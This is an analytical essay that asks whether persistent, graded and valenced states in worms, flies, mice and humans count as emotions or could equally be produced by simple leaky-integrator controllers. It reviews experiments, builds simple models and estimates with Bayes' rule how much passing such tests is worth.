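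The end of the response also needs a definition. Tee and colleagues compared the worms' speed after the shock with their speed before it, and counted an increase as lasting while the difference was statistically significant. This rule is reasonable, but the measured duration then depends on the number of animals. With more worms, a smaller difference is significant, so the same fading response appears to last longer. Tee and colleagues used between 32 and 46 worms in each condition, so their durations are comparable with each other, but less so with those of a laboratory that uses 10 worms or 200. A threshold fixed in advance, such as 20% above the speed of untreated animals at the same moment, would avoid this problem. The comparison with untreated animals matters because behaviour can drift for other reasons. The fly experimenters checked for this by testing untreated flies on three consecutive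 days and found no change.

### Choosing a measure of intensity

A response can grow in several ways, and researchers use at least four measures:

- Size: a hungry rat presses a lever faster for food, and a hen runs faster towards better food. Both examples come from Paul and Mendl.
- Duration: the response lasts longer after a stronger stimulus, as with the flies and the air puffs.
- Probability: more animals respond, or each responds more often. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes an experiment in which a heat shock made worms more likely to reverse direction afterwards.
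- A switch of behaviour: the animal does something different when the stimulus becomes stronger.

The measures can disagree, so the experimenter has to choose one before seeing the results. Otherwise, one of the four may well rise by chance and be chosen for that reason.

A switch of behaviour is the hardest of these to interpret. Rats and many other mammals freeze when a predator is some way off and flee when it comes closer. Squid and octopuses hide until the threat grows, then squirt ink and jet away. The Simons Foundation article treats a change from freezing to fleeing to fighting as a change in the scale of an emotion. This is plausible, because each behaviour suits a more urgent threat than the one before. But no single physical measure follows the sequence. A freezing animal does not move, so a researcher who recorded only speed could mistake this milder state for no response.

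Researchers therefore need to rank the behaviours before the experiment, using something other than the animal's response to the test stimulus. For example, they could observe which behaviour the species shows as a real predator gets closer. If they rank the behaviours afterwards, almost any set of responses can look graded.

Even a well-ordered sequence of responses does not require memory. A device with no internal state could freeze when a predator is within 10 metres, flee within 5 and fight within half a metre. To find out whether anything persists, the experimenter can move a model predator towards the animal and then away again. If the animal starts to flee when the predator comes within 5 metres but keeps fleeing until the predator is 8 metres away, its behaviour depends on what happened earlier. This is hysteresis, which a thermostat can also have. If the experimenter removes the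 predator altogether, an animal in a lasting state might return gradually through freezing to normal behaviour.

Testing whether a response is graded takes at least three stimulus levels. With stimuli of 0.5 and 1, the switch from the previous section looks graded, and only a third stimulus of 2 shows that its output is all-or-none. The three levels should lie between the threshold, below which there is no response, and the point at which the response saturates, or stops growing. In practice, finding that range will take five or more levels.

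Thresholds vary between conditions and animals. When Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues tapped the arenas of mated female flies, one round made the flies walk more but had no effect on wall-following, and a second round increased both. A researcher who used one round and recorded only wall-following would have found no response.

Averaging across animals can also make an all-or-none response look graded. Suppose each animal responds either fully or not at all, and their thresholds are spread evenly between strengths of 1 and 3. A stimulus of 1.5 then sets off 25% of them, 2 sets off 50% and 2.5 sets off 75%. The group's average rises smoothly although no single animal's response does. The experimenter has to plot individual animals, preferably testing each one at several strengths if repeated testing doesn't change them too much.

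Finally, the experimenter has to know which property of the stimulus to measure as its strength. A higher voltage also drives a larger current, so Tee and colleagues varied the salt in the agar to separate the two. With high salt, 30 volts produced about the current that 75 volts normally does, and with low salt, 75 volts produced about the current that 30 volts normally does. The worms' response varied with the voltage rather than the current.

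### Strength and length in the worm

Tee and colleagues conclude that the response to shock is scalable because the worms' speed stayed high for longer after 75 volts than after 30. They suggest that the response "may reflect a form of emotion", possibly akin to fear, because it is scalable, persists, and shows signs of negative valence, such as worms ignoring food after a shock. Their evidence for persistence is good, since a 5-second shock affected the worms for 90 seconds, but their evidence for graded intensity is much more mixed.

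After 5 or 30 seconds of shock at 75 volts, the after-effect lasted about as long as it did at 30 volts, or longer. After 45 seconds at 75 volts, it lasted more than 2 minutes, the longest in the experiment. But the worms did not speed up during or after a one-minute shock at 75 volts, whereas a minute at 30 volts raised their speed for about another minute. Most worms slowed down during the 75-volt shocks, and any increase in speed came only after the shock stopped. The stronger shock therefore produced a stronger response only for some shock lengths, and only after the shock had ended.

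Longer shocks had shorter after-effects, the opposite of what graded intensity requires. At 30 volts, the after-effect was longest after the shortest shock, lasted about a minute after shocks of half a minute to two minutes, and lasted about 30 seconds after a 4-minute shock.

A single leaky integrator can't reproduce these reversals if its input is the raw stimulus. While the voltage is constant, the amount in the store rises towards a fixed level and never falls, so a longer shock can't leave less in it. By the duration rule from the previous section, the after-effect of a longer shock must then last at least as long. For example, suppose the time constant is 90 seconds and the threshold is set so that the after-effect of a 5-second shock lasts the measured 90 seconds. The integrator then predicts an after-effect of 239 seconds for a 30-second shock and 346 seconds for a 4-minute shock,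 more than ten times the measured value. Other time constants would give different numbers in the same order. The integrator also can't explain why the worms returned to normal speed in the middle of a 10-minute shock, why they slowed down during shocks at 75 volts, or why a minute at 75 volts had no effect when 45 seconds had a large one.

Tee and colleagues suggest that sensory adaptation may explain why speed fell during the long 30-volt shocks. A simple model can show what difference it would make if the worm's sensor adapted as the bacterium's receptors do. Let s be the stimulus, a the sensor's adaptation and x the store that drives the running:

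τ × da/dt = −a + s and τ × dx/dt = −x + (s − a)

The store receives only the difference s − a, which shrinks during a long shock. When the shock ends, s is zero but a is not, so the sensor's signal becomes negative and drains the store. If both time constants are equal, a shock of length T leaves an after-effect that ends when the store is empty, after

T / (e^(T/τ) − 1)

This time gets shorter as T gets longer. The table compares the measurements with the two models, both of which have a time constant of 90 seconds.

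| Shock at 30 V | Measured after-effect | Leaky integrator alone | With an adapting sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 90 s | 90 s (fitted) | 88 s |
| 30 s | about 60 s | 239 s | 76 s |
| 2 min | about 60 s | 325 s | 43 s |
| 4 min | about 30 s | 346 s | 18 s |

The adapting model gets the order right and the sizes roughly right, but this doesn't prove that worms work this way. The model assumes that even a nearly empty store makes a worm run noticeably faster. Any threshold low enough for a 5-second shock to have an effect would keep the worm running for more than 6.5 minutes of continuous shock, but Tee and colleagues measured 5.5 minutes. The model also predicts that worms will briefly crawl more slowly than normal after a long shock, because the store overshoots zero. Experimenters could look for this slowing in recordings of individual worms.

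Adaptation doesn't explain the results at 75 volts. In this model, a stronger stimulus raises a and x in the same proportion, so the store empties at the same time whatever the voltage. The model predicts an after-effect of 69 seconds for a 45-second shock and 63 seconds for a 60-second shock, but Tee and colleagues found one of more than 2 minutes after the 45-second shock and none after the 60-second shock. Something else must have happened between 45 and 60 seconds.

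Heat is one possible explanation for the missing response after a minute at 75 volts. Nakasone and colleagues give the current as about 80 milliamps at 30 volts and 200 at 75, so the stronger shock delivers 6.25 times the power. If a minute at 30 volts warms the agar by 1.6 °C, a minute at 75 volts should warm it by about 10 °C, to more than 31 °C. Worms probably don't run because they feel warmth, since the temperature-blind mutants also ran after 30 seconds at 75 volts, but a worm that is too hot may be unable to run. The shock may also disrupt movement directly. *Anticonvulsant effects of novel and repurposed drugs on docetaxel-induced neuropathy* describes a test in which a 3-second shock of 47 volts across a 1 cm gap causes seizure-like behaviour in worms. That field is nearly four times as strong as Tee and colleagues' 75 volts over 6 cm and has a much higher frequency, so the comparison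 is only suggestive. Touching the worms after the 1-minute shock would help separate these explanations. If they crawl away normally, their motor system is working and the missing response needs a different explanation.

On this evidence, the worm meets the persistence criterion but does not clearly meet the graded intensity criterion. A better test would use at least three voltages, the same shock lengths at each, and temperature measurements throughout. It would be informative even if the response is not graded, because a response that falls as the stimulus lengthens already excludes the simplest controller.

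### Equal intensity with unequal duration

In the leaky integrator, the size and duration of a response always increase together. Paul, Edgar and colleagues (2018), in *Examining affective structure in chickens*, aimed to measure them separately in hens. They used a conditioned place preference test, in which an animal learns to associate a place with an event and the experimenter then measures how long it spends there.

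The experimenters used an apparatus with four chambers, two red and two yellow, with one of each colour striped. The hens first explored it freely, which gave a baseline. Over the next three days, each hen had three 5-minute sessions in one chamber with an unpleasant stimulus and three in another chamber without it. The stimulus was a puff of air, a spray of water, a robotic snake or a recording of other hens' alarm calls, with 12 hens for each. The hens then moved freely for ten minutes on each of three consecutive days. The experimenters measured intensity by the drop in time spent in the chamber where the stimulus had occurred, and persistence by the number of days the drop lasted.

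The snake and the alarm calls had no significant effect. On the first day, the air puff and the water spray each reduced time in the chamber by about 20% of the test's length. Avoidance was significant on the first two days after the air puff and on all three days after the water spray. Paul and colleagues conclude that persistence and intensity may not always reflect each other.

The result is weaker than it looks because the hens had further sessions with the stimulus up to 90 minutes before each test, to refresh the association. The stimulus was therefore recent on the third day, and the loss of avoidance may only mean that hens get used to air puffs sooner than to water. Avoiding a place is also a learned response, and a hen can remember that a chamber is unpleasant without remaining in an emotional state, much as people avoid a restaurant that once made them ill. Paul and colleagues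 also did not compare the two durations directly. One group's avoidance was significant on the third day and the other's was not, but this doesn't show that the groups differed significantly, and by then the air-puff group had only 11 hens.

Even so, the study suggests a good test. By the duration rule, two stimuli that fill a leaky integrator to the same peak must produce responses of the same duration. If the response lasts 42 seconds after an air puff and 80 seconds after a water spray with the same peak, a single leaky integrator can't produce both. The argument holds even without exponential decay, as long as one stored number determines everything that happens after the stimulus, because responses that start from the same number must then follow the same course.

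To run the test, an experimenter would adjust the strength of two different stimuli until the response is equally large at the moment each one stops, and then time the decay. Both responses have to be below their maximum, since otherwise two different amounts in the store could produce the same visible peak. The checks on the surroundings and the body matter here too, because a hen with wet feathers is still receiving the stimulus. (Paul and colleagues dried their hens after each session.)

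Unequal durations would show that the system stores at least two numbers, or that its rate of decay depends on the stimulus. Engineers can easily build a controller with two stores, and the worm neurons that Baskoylu and colleagues found, which have different timescales, may be such a controller. Equal durations across many unrelated stimuli with equal peaks would suggest that the stimuli feed the same store.

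## Fitting a simple controller to states accepted as emotional

A single leaky integrator could not reproduce how long worms kept running after shocks of different lengths. But few people are sure that worms have emotions, so this failure is weak evidence about emotion. A better test uses the states most widely accepted as emotional, such as aggression or sexual arousal in mice and happiness in people. The fruit fly's response to an overhead shadow is less widely accepted, but it is a useful place to start because the researchers who studied it modeled it with a leaky integrator.

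### Flies under a passing shadow

Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, kept fruit flies in an enclosed arena and repeatedly passed a shadow over them, as a predator overhead might. The flies ran faster and hopped more, in a graded way, and continued to do so after the shadows stopped. They occasionally froze. The shadows also drove feeding flies off their food, and the more shadows the flies had seen, the longer they took to return.

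Gibson and colleagues found that they could model these responses with an internal state that behaves as a leaky integrator of exposure to the shadows. In the simplest version, each shadow adds one unit to a store, the store drains between shadows, and a fly returns to the food when the store falls below a threshold. If a fraction r of the store remains when the next shadow arrives, then after n shadows it holds

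(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

units, and the delay follows from the duration rule, τ × ln(peak / θ). Take a time constant of 60 seconds, a shadow every 5 seconds and a threshold of 0.5 (all three numbers are invented). The fly stays away for 81 seconds after two shadows, 118 after four, 150 after eight and 175 after sixteen. With these values no number of shadows can keep it away for more than 193 seconds, because the store eventually loses as much between shadows as each new one adds. Delays that kept rising in proportion to the number of shadows would therefore count against the model. A longer delay could also have a duller cause. If more shadows drive the flies farther from the food, they have farther to walk back, so an experimenter needs to know how far away each fly is when the shadows stop.

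Gibson and colleagues use the integrator to describe how an emotion-like state, possibly analogous to fear in mammals, builds up and fades. A sceptic can use the same integrator to argue that the flies' behaviour needs no emotion to explain it, since a leaky store is enough and a heater can have one too. In Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?* Gibson says that "we cannot get at the question of whether or not flies have feelings".

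In a shared arena, one fly's hop may startle another, and a group average can hide how each fly responds. *Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease* describes a later version of the test that avoids both problems by putting each fly in its own narrow tunnel. A display above the 13 tunnels passes 40 shadows of 2 seconds each in a 40-minute session. The intervals between shadows average about a minute but vary unpredictably, so that the flies can't learn when to expect the next one. At that spacing, a store with a time constant of a few seconds would be empty before each shadow, while one with a time constant of several minutes would still be filling up.

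*Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* reports that using light to switch on either of two types of neuron, aIPg or pC1d, made flies attack while the light was on. Stimulating aIPg also left the flies more ready to attack for minutes afterwards, although their behaviour didn't show this at the time. Stimulating pC1d alone did not have this lasting effect, but stimulating it together with a neighbouring type, pC1e, did. Someone who watched only while the light was on could therefore not have told which flies had entered a persistent state. Neither aIPg nor pC1d kept firing after the stimulation, so the state is stored elsewhere, perhaps in the neurons they connect to. This agrees with Adolphs's description of such neurons in flies as recruiting a wider network and changing how likely an outside stimulus is to set off the behaviour,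 rather than producing the behaviour by themselves.

### Aggression in the mouse hypothalamus

The best-measured case comes from the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that controls innate behaviours such as mating and fighting. Male mice attack when researchers stimulate certain neurons in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, and natural fighting stops when they silence these neurons. Yet few of the neurons are active specifically during attacks. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) therefore analyses the activity of the whole population. It uses recordings that earlier studies made with miniature microscopes on the heads of six male mice while an intruder was in the cage.

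They fitted a model that first compresses the activity of all the recorded neurons into seven or eight numbers, or dimensions. It then divides the recording into three or four states, each with a linear equation that predicts how the numbers change over time. From each equation they could calculate how quickly activity along each dimension dies away. If 99% remains after one second, for instance, the time constant is −1 / ln 0.99, or about 100 seconds.

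In the state where most attacks occurred, one dimension had a time constant above 100 seconds, much longer than the others. Activity along it rose as a fight escalated. On a normalised scale, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted him, a mild form of aggression in mice, and 0.82 during attacks. A single threshold on this activity separated sniffing from the more aggressive behaviours with an F1 score of 0.89 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect), and none of the other dimensions did better than chance. The dimension accounted for about a fifth of the variation in neural activity, and about a fifth of the neurons contributed to it.

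Its activity also persisted. A bout of attack lasted about 5 seconds on average, but the state around it lasted about 80. After the experimenters removed the intruder, activity stayed high and then declined over tens of seconds. If zero on the scale is the resting level and the time constant is exactly 100 seconds, activity would fall from the attack average to the mounting average in 22 seconds and to the sniffing average in 101. When a second intruder arrived 30 to 60 seconds after the first left, activity jumped away from its course and then returned to nearly the same point. This behaviour is called a "line attractor" because disturbances in other directions fade while the position along the line is kept.

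Much of this is what a leaky integrator would do, and Nair and colleagues make the same comparison for the slow decline. They also found that mice with longer time constants spent more time attacking. The two measures were strongly correlated across 14 animals (r² = 0.77), though the influence may partly run the other way, since a mouse that keeps attacking also gives a steadier signal from which to estimate the time constant. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) reanalysed the data from one mouse with a different method and found a region of slow change in the same place.

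The method doesn't find an integrator in every region. Nair and colleagues also applied it to the medial preoptic area, which can trigger mating, and found no slow dimension during either mating or fighting. Activity there cycled quickly, with different neurons firing in turn during sniffing, mounting and intromission. This shows that the slow dimension in the first region is not a by-product of the fitting. Researchers who recorded only from the preoptic area, however, would have concluded that a mating mouse has no persistent state. The preoptic area may not always work this way. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* reports sustained changes in its activity after mice attacked pups, and these followed the whole aggressive period more closely than any single attack.

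### Filling the store directly

A good fit to recordings cannot establish that the hypothalamus itself holds the total, because the activity might rise when some other region keeps sending a stronger signal. More generally, different mechanisms can produce activity that an observer can't tell apart, given suitable inputs. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, give three examples from theories of decision-making: decay towards one resting point, perfect accumulation along a line, and a switch between two stable states. They simulated all three and disturbed the simulated activity at random moments. A model trained on the disturbed data recovered each mechanism, provided that it allowed for nonlinear dynamics. A linear model merged the switch's two stable states into one.

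*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports such disturbances in living mice. The experimenters had to hold each mouse's head still under the microscope, so the mice could not fight. Because many of the neurons active during fighting also respond when a mouse watches others fight, the experimenters let each mouse watch, fitted the model, and picked out the five neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension. They then removed the fighting mice and stimulated those five neurons with a laser in 2-second pulses, 20 seconds apart.

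Each pulse brought activity in the wider group of slow neurons to a higher peak, after which it declined slowly without returning to where it had started. The effect scaled with laser power. Neurons within the group that the laser had not targeted also accumulated the pulses, so at least part of the storage depends on the connections between cells. In five neurons from a faster dimension, activity rose with each pulse and was gone before the next. When the experimenters first raised activity along the slow dimension with one set of pulses and then stimulated the fast neurons, the activity returned to its new, higher level. Brain activity therefore seems able to settle at several points along a line, unlike a thermostat's switch, which has only two positions.

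The total stopped growing after the third pulse, whereas the output of a purely linear leaky integrator with a time constant of 100 seconds would have kept rising. With pulses starting 22 seconds apart, that output would have reached only 48% of its final level by then, and the fourth pulse would still have added about half as much as the first. For the leak alone to stop the growth so early, the time constant would have to be about 22 seconds, and the activity would then fall 60% from each peak before the next pulse. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line attractor has a limited length. In control terms, the integrator has an upper limit, which also protects it from windup.

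The stimulation did not visibly change the behaviour of the held mice, so the experiment shows that the store holds graded amounts, but not that the amount makes the animal fight. For that link, Nair and colleagues cite earlier work with free-moving males, in which stimulating the wider population more and more strongly produced first sniffing, then mounting, then attack.

### Mating, and a leak that changes with hormones

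Male mice have a similar slow dimension in the same region when they are with a female. It ramps up from sniffing through mounting to intromission, but shares only about 8% of its neurons with the aggressive one. One could not tell from the time constants alone whether the male was fighting or mating.

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found the same thing in females. In 15 mice, the slowest dimension had a mean time constant of 111 seconds, against 25 seconds for the next slowest. Activity along the slowest dimension rose across successive bouts of copulation and peaked just before the male ejaculated. They then fitted an explicit integrator that took the male's sniffing, mounting and intromission as its input. It fitted well (r² = 0.88), with a time constant of over 200 seconds. The gap between the two estimates shows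 that how slowly a store seems to drain depends partly on what the researcher counts as its input.

The smell of the male is unlikely to fully explain the lasting activity. When Liu and colleagues put the male in a perforated container, where the female could smell him but he could not mount her, individual neurons' activity persisted for about 14 seconds by their measure, instead of 20.

The slow dimension depended on hormones and appeared and disappeared over the oestrus cycle. When a female was not receptive, the integrator was weak or absent, however much contact she had with a male. An engineer could match this by adding a second, slower signal that opens the leak on some days and closes it on others. This would make the controller more complicated without making it more obviously emotional.

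### Happiness as a decaying sum

People can report how they feel, so in humans nobody has to infer from behaviour that a state is emotional. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave people a series of choices between a certain reward and a gamble and repeatedly asked them how happy they were. Their equation, as *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* writes it out, is

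happiness(t) = w0 + w1 × Σ γ^(t−j) × CR_j + w2 × Σ γ^(t−j) × EV_j + w3 × Σ γ^(t−j) × RPE_j

where t is the current trial and each sum runs over all trials j up to and including it. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of a chosen gamble, meaning its average return, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the gamble paid and its expected value. If a person accepts an even chance of £10 or nothing, EV is £5, and RPE is +£5 after a win or −£5 after a loss. The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each kind of event matters to that person, w0 is a baseline, and γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1.

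Each sum is a leaky integrator that moves in steps. On every trial the old total is multiplied by γ and the new event is added, so the time constant is −1 / ln γ trials. At γ = 0.67, a surprise keeps 67% of its effect one trial later, 45% after two and 14% after five. A £10 surprise has twice the effect of a £5 one at every stage. The third sum most closely resembles integral control, because it adds up prediction errors, which are differences between expected and actual values. *Language sentiment* describes w0 as a baseline happiness set point, but it isn't one in the engineering sense, because happiness returns to w0 only as the sums leak away, and nothing in the equation acts to restore it.

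Rutledge and colleagues found that this combination of recent expectations and prediction errors explained people's ratings, while current earnings did not. They repeated the result with 18,420 participants. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one preregistered replication in its replication record, under the entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. That replication, by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues in 2021, mostly confirmed the results.

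The equation's fit varies across later studies. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* adapted it to decisions that affect another person and found an average forgetting factor of 0.67, a time constant of about 2.5 trials. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* used a simpler version with one decaying sum of past rewards. Its forgetting factor was 0.40, a time constant of about 1.1 trials, and the model accounted for only 26% of the variation in the ratings. A single store of recent rewards therefore contributes to a person's momentary happiness, but in that experiment most of the variation came from something else or was noise.

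Other researchers have disagreed about what the sum should include. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* compared eleven models on a learning task in which the chances of winning were either stable or changing. A model based on the estimated chance of winning and the surprise at winning or losing, regardless of the amount at stake, explained 58% of the variation in the stable condition and 62% in the changing one. The corresponding model based on expected and surprising amounts of money explained 43% and 48%. But a model that used only recent wins and losses did about as well as the best model, explaining 57% and 63%. By the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, this simpler model was 34 points worse than the best model in the stable condition and 35 points better in the changing one.

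All eleven models had a forgetting factor, so the comparison could test what happiness sums but not whether it is a leaky sum. Two papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* compared five decaying-sum models, some with terms for inequality between partners or for the partner's prediction errors. *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* began with the 2014 equation and added or removed components one at a time.

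### The same dynamics without emotion

Each of these cases has a counterpart that almost nobody would call emotional.

When you look to the side, elastic tissue pulls the eye back towards the centre, so your muscles have to keep pulling to hold its position. The command that moves the eye is a brief burst that codes the eye's speed. Neurons in the brainstem add up these bursts, and the total sets how hard the muscles pull afterwards. A 20-degree jump leaves twice the total of a 10-degree jump. In complete darkness, where vision can't correct the error, the eye drifts back towards the centre, which shows that this integrator leaks too, with a time constant of tens of seconds in healthy people. Vinograd and colleagues name eye position and head direction as standard examples of the continuous quantities that such networks are thought to store.

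Working memory provides a second match. In an experiment by Romo and colleagues (1999), monkeys felt a vibration on a fingertip, waited a few seconds, felt another and reported which had the higher frequency. Between the vibrations, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired at a rate that depended on the first frequency, rising steadily with it in some neurons and falling in others. This activity is persistent and graded, and it represents a number that the monkey needs for a few seconds. Nair and colleagues note that researchers had already found line attractors in brain regions involved in decisions, spatial mapping and sensory discrimination, which made it surprising to find one in the hypothalamus.

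Zebrafish larvae turn to follow the movement of the scene around them. In *Neural circuits for evidence accumulation and decision making in larval zebrafish*, Bahl and Engert showed them fields of moving dots and varied how clear the direction of motion was. The larvae accumulated evidence about the motion and retained it for many seconds. Their behaviour closely matched a bounded leaky integrator, whose total cannot exceed a limit. The mouse's aggressive state, which reaches a ceiling after the third laser pulse, seems to be the same type of integrator. When a flying fruit fly steers to follow a moving scene, its turning also builds up like a leaky sum of the motion, so fruit flies appear to use a leaky integrator both to steer and to stay away from a shadow.

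| System | What fills the store | How long it lasts | Widely accepted as emotional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly after shadows | Passing shadows | Long enough to delay feeding | Disputed |
| Male mouse fighting | Encounter with another male | Time constant over 100 s | Yes |
| Female mouse mating | Contact with a male | Time constant 111 s, or over 200 s | Yes |
| Human happiness | Expectations, rewards and surprises | About 1 to 2.5 trials | Yes |
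| Eye position | Commands to move the eye | Tens of seconds | No |
| Monkey's memory of a vibration | Vibration frequency | A few seconds | No |
| Zebrafish following motion | Moving dots | Many seconds | No |
| Heater's register | Degree-hours of cold | Until excess warmth cancels it | No |

A minimum time constant would be easy to measure, but it wouldn't separate emotional stores from the others, even though the table shows minutes for the first group and seconds for the second. A minimum that excluded the eye's integrator would also exclude startle, and it would still include the heater's register, which can hold its total for a whole winter. The eye's integrator may well outlast a small disappointment in a gambling task. Each store's time constant seems to suit its job, and those jobs don't divide neatly into emotional and non-emotional ones.

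### What a good fit shows

A state can therefore be a leaky integrator and still be emotional. A leaky sum describes part of human happiness, so if that description were enough to rule out emotion in the fly's response to the shadow, it would rule out human happiness too. Calling the fly's response "just" a leaky integrator implies that nothing else is involved, which a fit to one variable can't show. In the mouse, the slow dimension accounted for a fifth of the variation in neural activity, and in people the equation leaves much of the variation in happiness ratings unexplained. A sceptic would need different evidence to show that the fly's response involves nothing more.

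The other consequence is that we can't tell from the dynamics alone whether a state is emotional. The equation for a draining store contains nothing that distinguishes a fight from a glance to the side. Better measurements of the time constant or a better fit would not help, since the integrator also fits the zebrafish data closely.

Nair and colleagues leave the question open even for their mice. They propose that the position along the line may encode how strong the animal's aggressive drive is. But they also suggest that the region may be accumulating evidence for a decision, with mounting and attack each beginning when the total passes its own threshold. On that second account, the mouse's store serves the same kind of function as the zebrafish's. They point out that the two accounts are compatible, and the recordings fit both. The evidence favouring the first comes from comparing females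 that differ in aggression, not from dynamics. Certain neurons in the same region of female mice are strongly active in mothers that attack intruders of either sex, but barely active in females that don't fight. Their activity therefore seems to follow the female's own readiness to attack and not just the kind of intruder in front of her.

### What passing the two tests is worth

On the evidential reading, passing both tests is weaker evidence of emotion when the alternatives include controllers with memory. To estimate how much weaker, suppose that before any test we give a state a 0.2 probability of being emotional, and that emotional states pass both tests 90% of the time. Reflexes pass 5% of the time, because some are long and graded. Controllers with memory pass 80% of the time, since integrators usually pass but a single switch with hysteresis doesn't. These figures are illustrative,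 but the conclusion does not depend much on their exact values.

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 if the only alternative is a reflex, which raises the probability to 0.82. If the alternative is a controller with memory, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the probability rises only to 0.22.

In practice the alternatives will be a mixture of both, and even a small share of controllers does a lot of damage:

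| Controllers among the non-emotional alternatives | Probability of emotion after a pass |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| All | 0.22 |

If controllers make up about 23% of the alternatives, a pass brings the probability of emotion only to one half. Their share is probably much higher in animals, since steering, eye movement and memory alone involve many integrators.

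A failed test is slightly more informative than a pass when the alternative is a controller. Emotional states fail 10% of the time and controllers 20%, so a failure lowers the probability that the state is emotional from 0.2 to 0.11. But a failure may also mean that the researcher recorded from the wrong place, as the case of the preoptic area shows.

The 90% figure may also be too high. Liu and colleagues mention persistence and escalation among their reasons for suspecting an internal state behind female mating behaviour. If researchers use these two properties to choose which animal states to treat as emotional, the chosen states will usually have them. Human happiness is less affected by this problem because people identify it by report, but one case can't establish a percentage. If the real figure were 70%, controllers would pass more often than emotions, so a pass would be slight evidence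 for a controller over an emotion.

Raising the probability from 0.22 to 0.8 would take a further test that emotional states pass about 14 times as often as controllers with memory, for example 70% of the time against 5%. Two further tests with ratios of about 3.8 each would also be enough, provided that passing one doesn't make a controller more likely to pass the other.

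## Adding conditions on how widely the state acts

Some further conditions that might separate emotions from controllers concern how widely a state acts. The heater's register adds up one measurement over time and drives one output, while anger can affect much of what a person does in an evening. We can test each condition by designing the simplest machine that meets it and looking for a clear case of emotion that doesn't.

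### Opposed responses and valence

In its simplest form, the valence condition requires only opposed behaviours, such as approach and withdrawal. Anderson and Adolphs take the idea from Darwin, who described the contrasting postures of hostile and affectionate dogs. The wing displays of male fruit flies may be another example, since a male holds one wing out sideways to sing to a female and raises both to threaten another male. But most if not all animals that move can approach and withdraw, as Paul and Mendl point out, so the condition excludes very few species.

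Requiring opposed responses also excludes few machines. A thermostat connected to a heater and an air conditioner heats a room that is 3 °C too cold (an error of +3) and cools one that is 3 °C too warm (an error of −3). These responses are opposed, and they can be graded too.

The thermostat doesn't distinguish good from bad. Both rooms are equally far from the target, so both errors are bad, and the sign of the error shows only which way to act. Michael Inzlicht, Bruce Bartholow and Jacob Hirsh define affect in *Emotional foundations of cognitive control* as psychological states that involve valuation, a judgement of "good-for-me" or "bad-for-me". The closest equivalent in the thermostat would be the negative of the error's size, which is −3 in both rooms and 0 at the target.

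A stronger condition is therefore that the system ranks different events on one scale from bad to good, and acts to move up it. A slightly more complex thermostat meets this condition. Suppose it controls a heater, a fan and an air conditioner without information about what each one does. Every ten minutes it changes one setting. If the error is smaller at the next reading, it keeps the change, and otherwise it reverses it. A cold draught and strong sunshine then both count as bad, and anything that corrects either counts as good. The device needs to store only its previous reading and its last change. One could object that the thermostat is not harmed if the room freezes, but that concerns whose good is at stake, not how widely the state acts.

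Even a change from a good state to a bad one is easy to produce. The psychologists Solomon and Corbit proposed that an event triggers a quick process and a slower one that opposes it, and that our feeling is the difference between the two. A parachutist's terror, for example, gives way to elation on landing. *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* (2026) builds this theory from standard low-pass filters, which smooth and delay a signal, and does not present the controller as new. The controller has essentially the same structure as the filtered derivative, whose output also rebounded with the opposite sign when the stimulus stopped.

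The direction in which an animal moves is a poor test of valence. An angry person moves towards an opponent but feels bad, and someone who has escaped from a fire has moved away from it but feels good. Opposite expressions can also mislead. Anderson and Adolphs note that fear widens the eyes and nostrils while disgust narrows them, although both are negative. A better test is whether the animal later seeks or avoids something that accompanied the state, such as a place or smell. Male fruit flies come to prefer a place with an odour that was present when they mated. An experimenter can also check whether the effects of two unrelated bad events add up and whether a good event offsets a bad one, as should happen if all these events affect valence on a single scale.

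A strict valence condition might wrongly exclude surprise, which can be pleasant, unpleasant or neither. Someone who defines emotions as always pleasant or unpleasant will reply that neutral surprise isn't an emotion, and I know of no measurement that could settle this. Adding the condition therefore does little harm, but it excludes only the simplest controllers.

### Effects on unrelated stimuli

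Generalization concerns responses to unrelated stimuli. A second draught is too similar to the first to count as unrelated. A reasonable definition is that an unrelated stimulus reaches a different sense from the first and normally requires a different response. The heater has only one sensor, so it fails this condition.

A burglar alarm with two sensors can meet this condition. Suppose that a rattling window adds 1 to a leaky store, and that a camera scores any movement from 0 to 1. The alarm sounds if the score exceeds 0.6 minus 0.2 times the amount in the store. When the store is empty, a cat that scores 0.5 doesn't set off the alarm. Just after a rattle, the threshold is 0.4, so the same cat sets it off. If the store has a time constant of 20 minutes, the cat can set off the alarm for about 14 minutes (20 × ln 2) after the rattle.

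The alarm would also show the effect that researchers look for in a judgement-bias test, where an animal learns that one cue predicts something good and another something bad. The animal then has a good or bad experience unrelated to the cues, and the experimenter presents an ambiguous cue, such as one halfway between the two. An animal in a bad state should more often treat the ambiguous cue as the bad one, much as an anxious person reads a short email as hostile.

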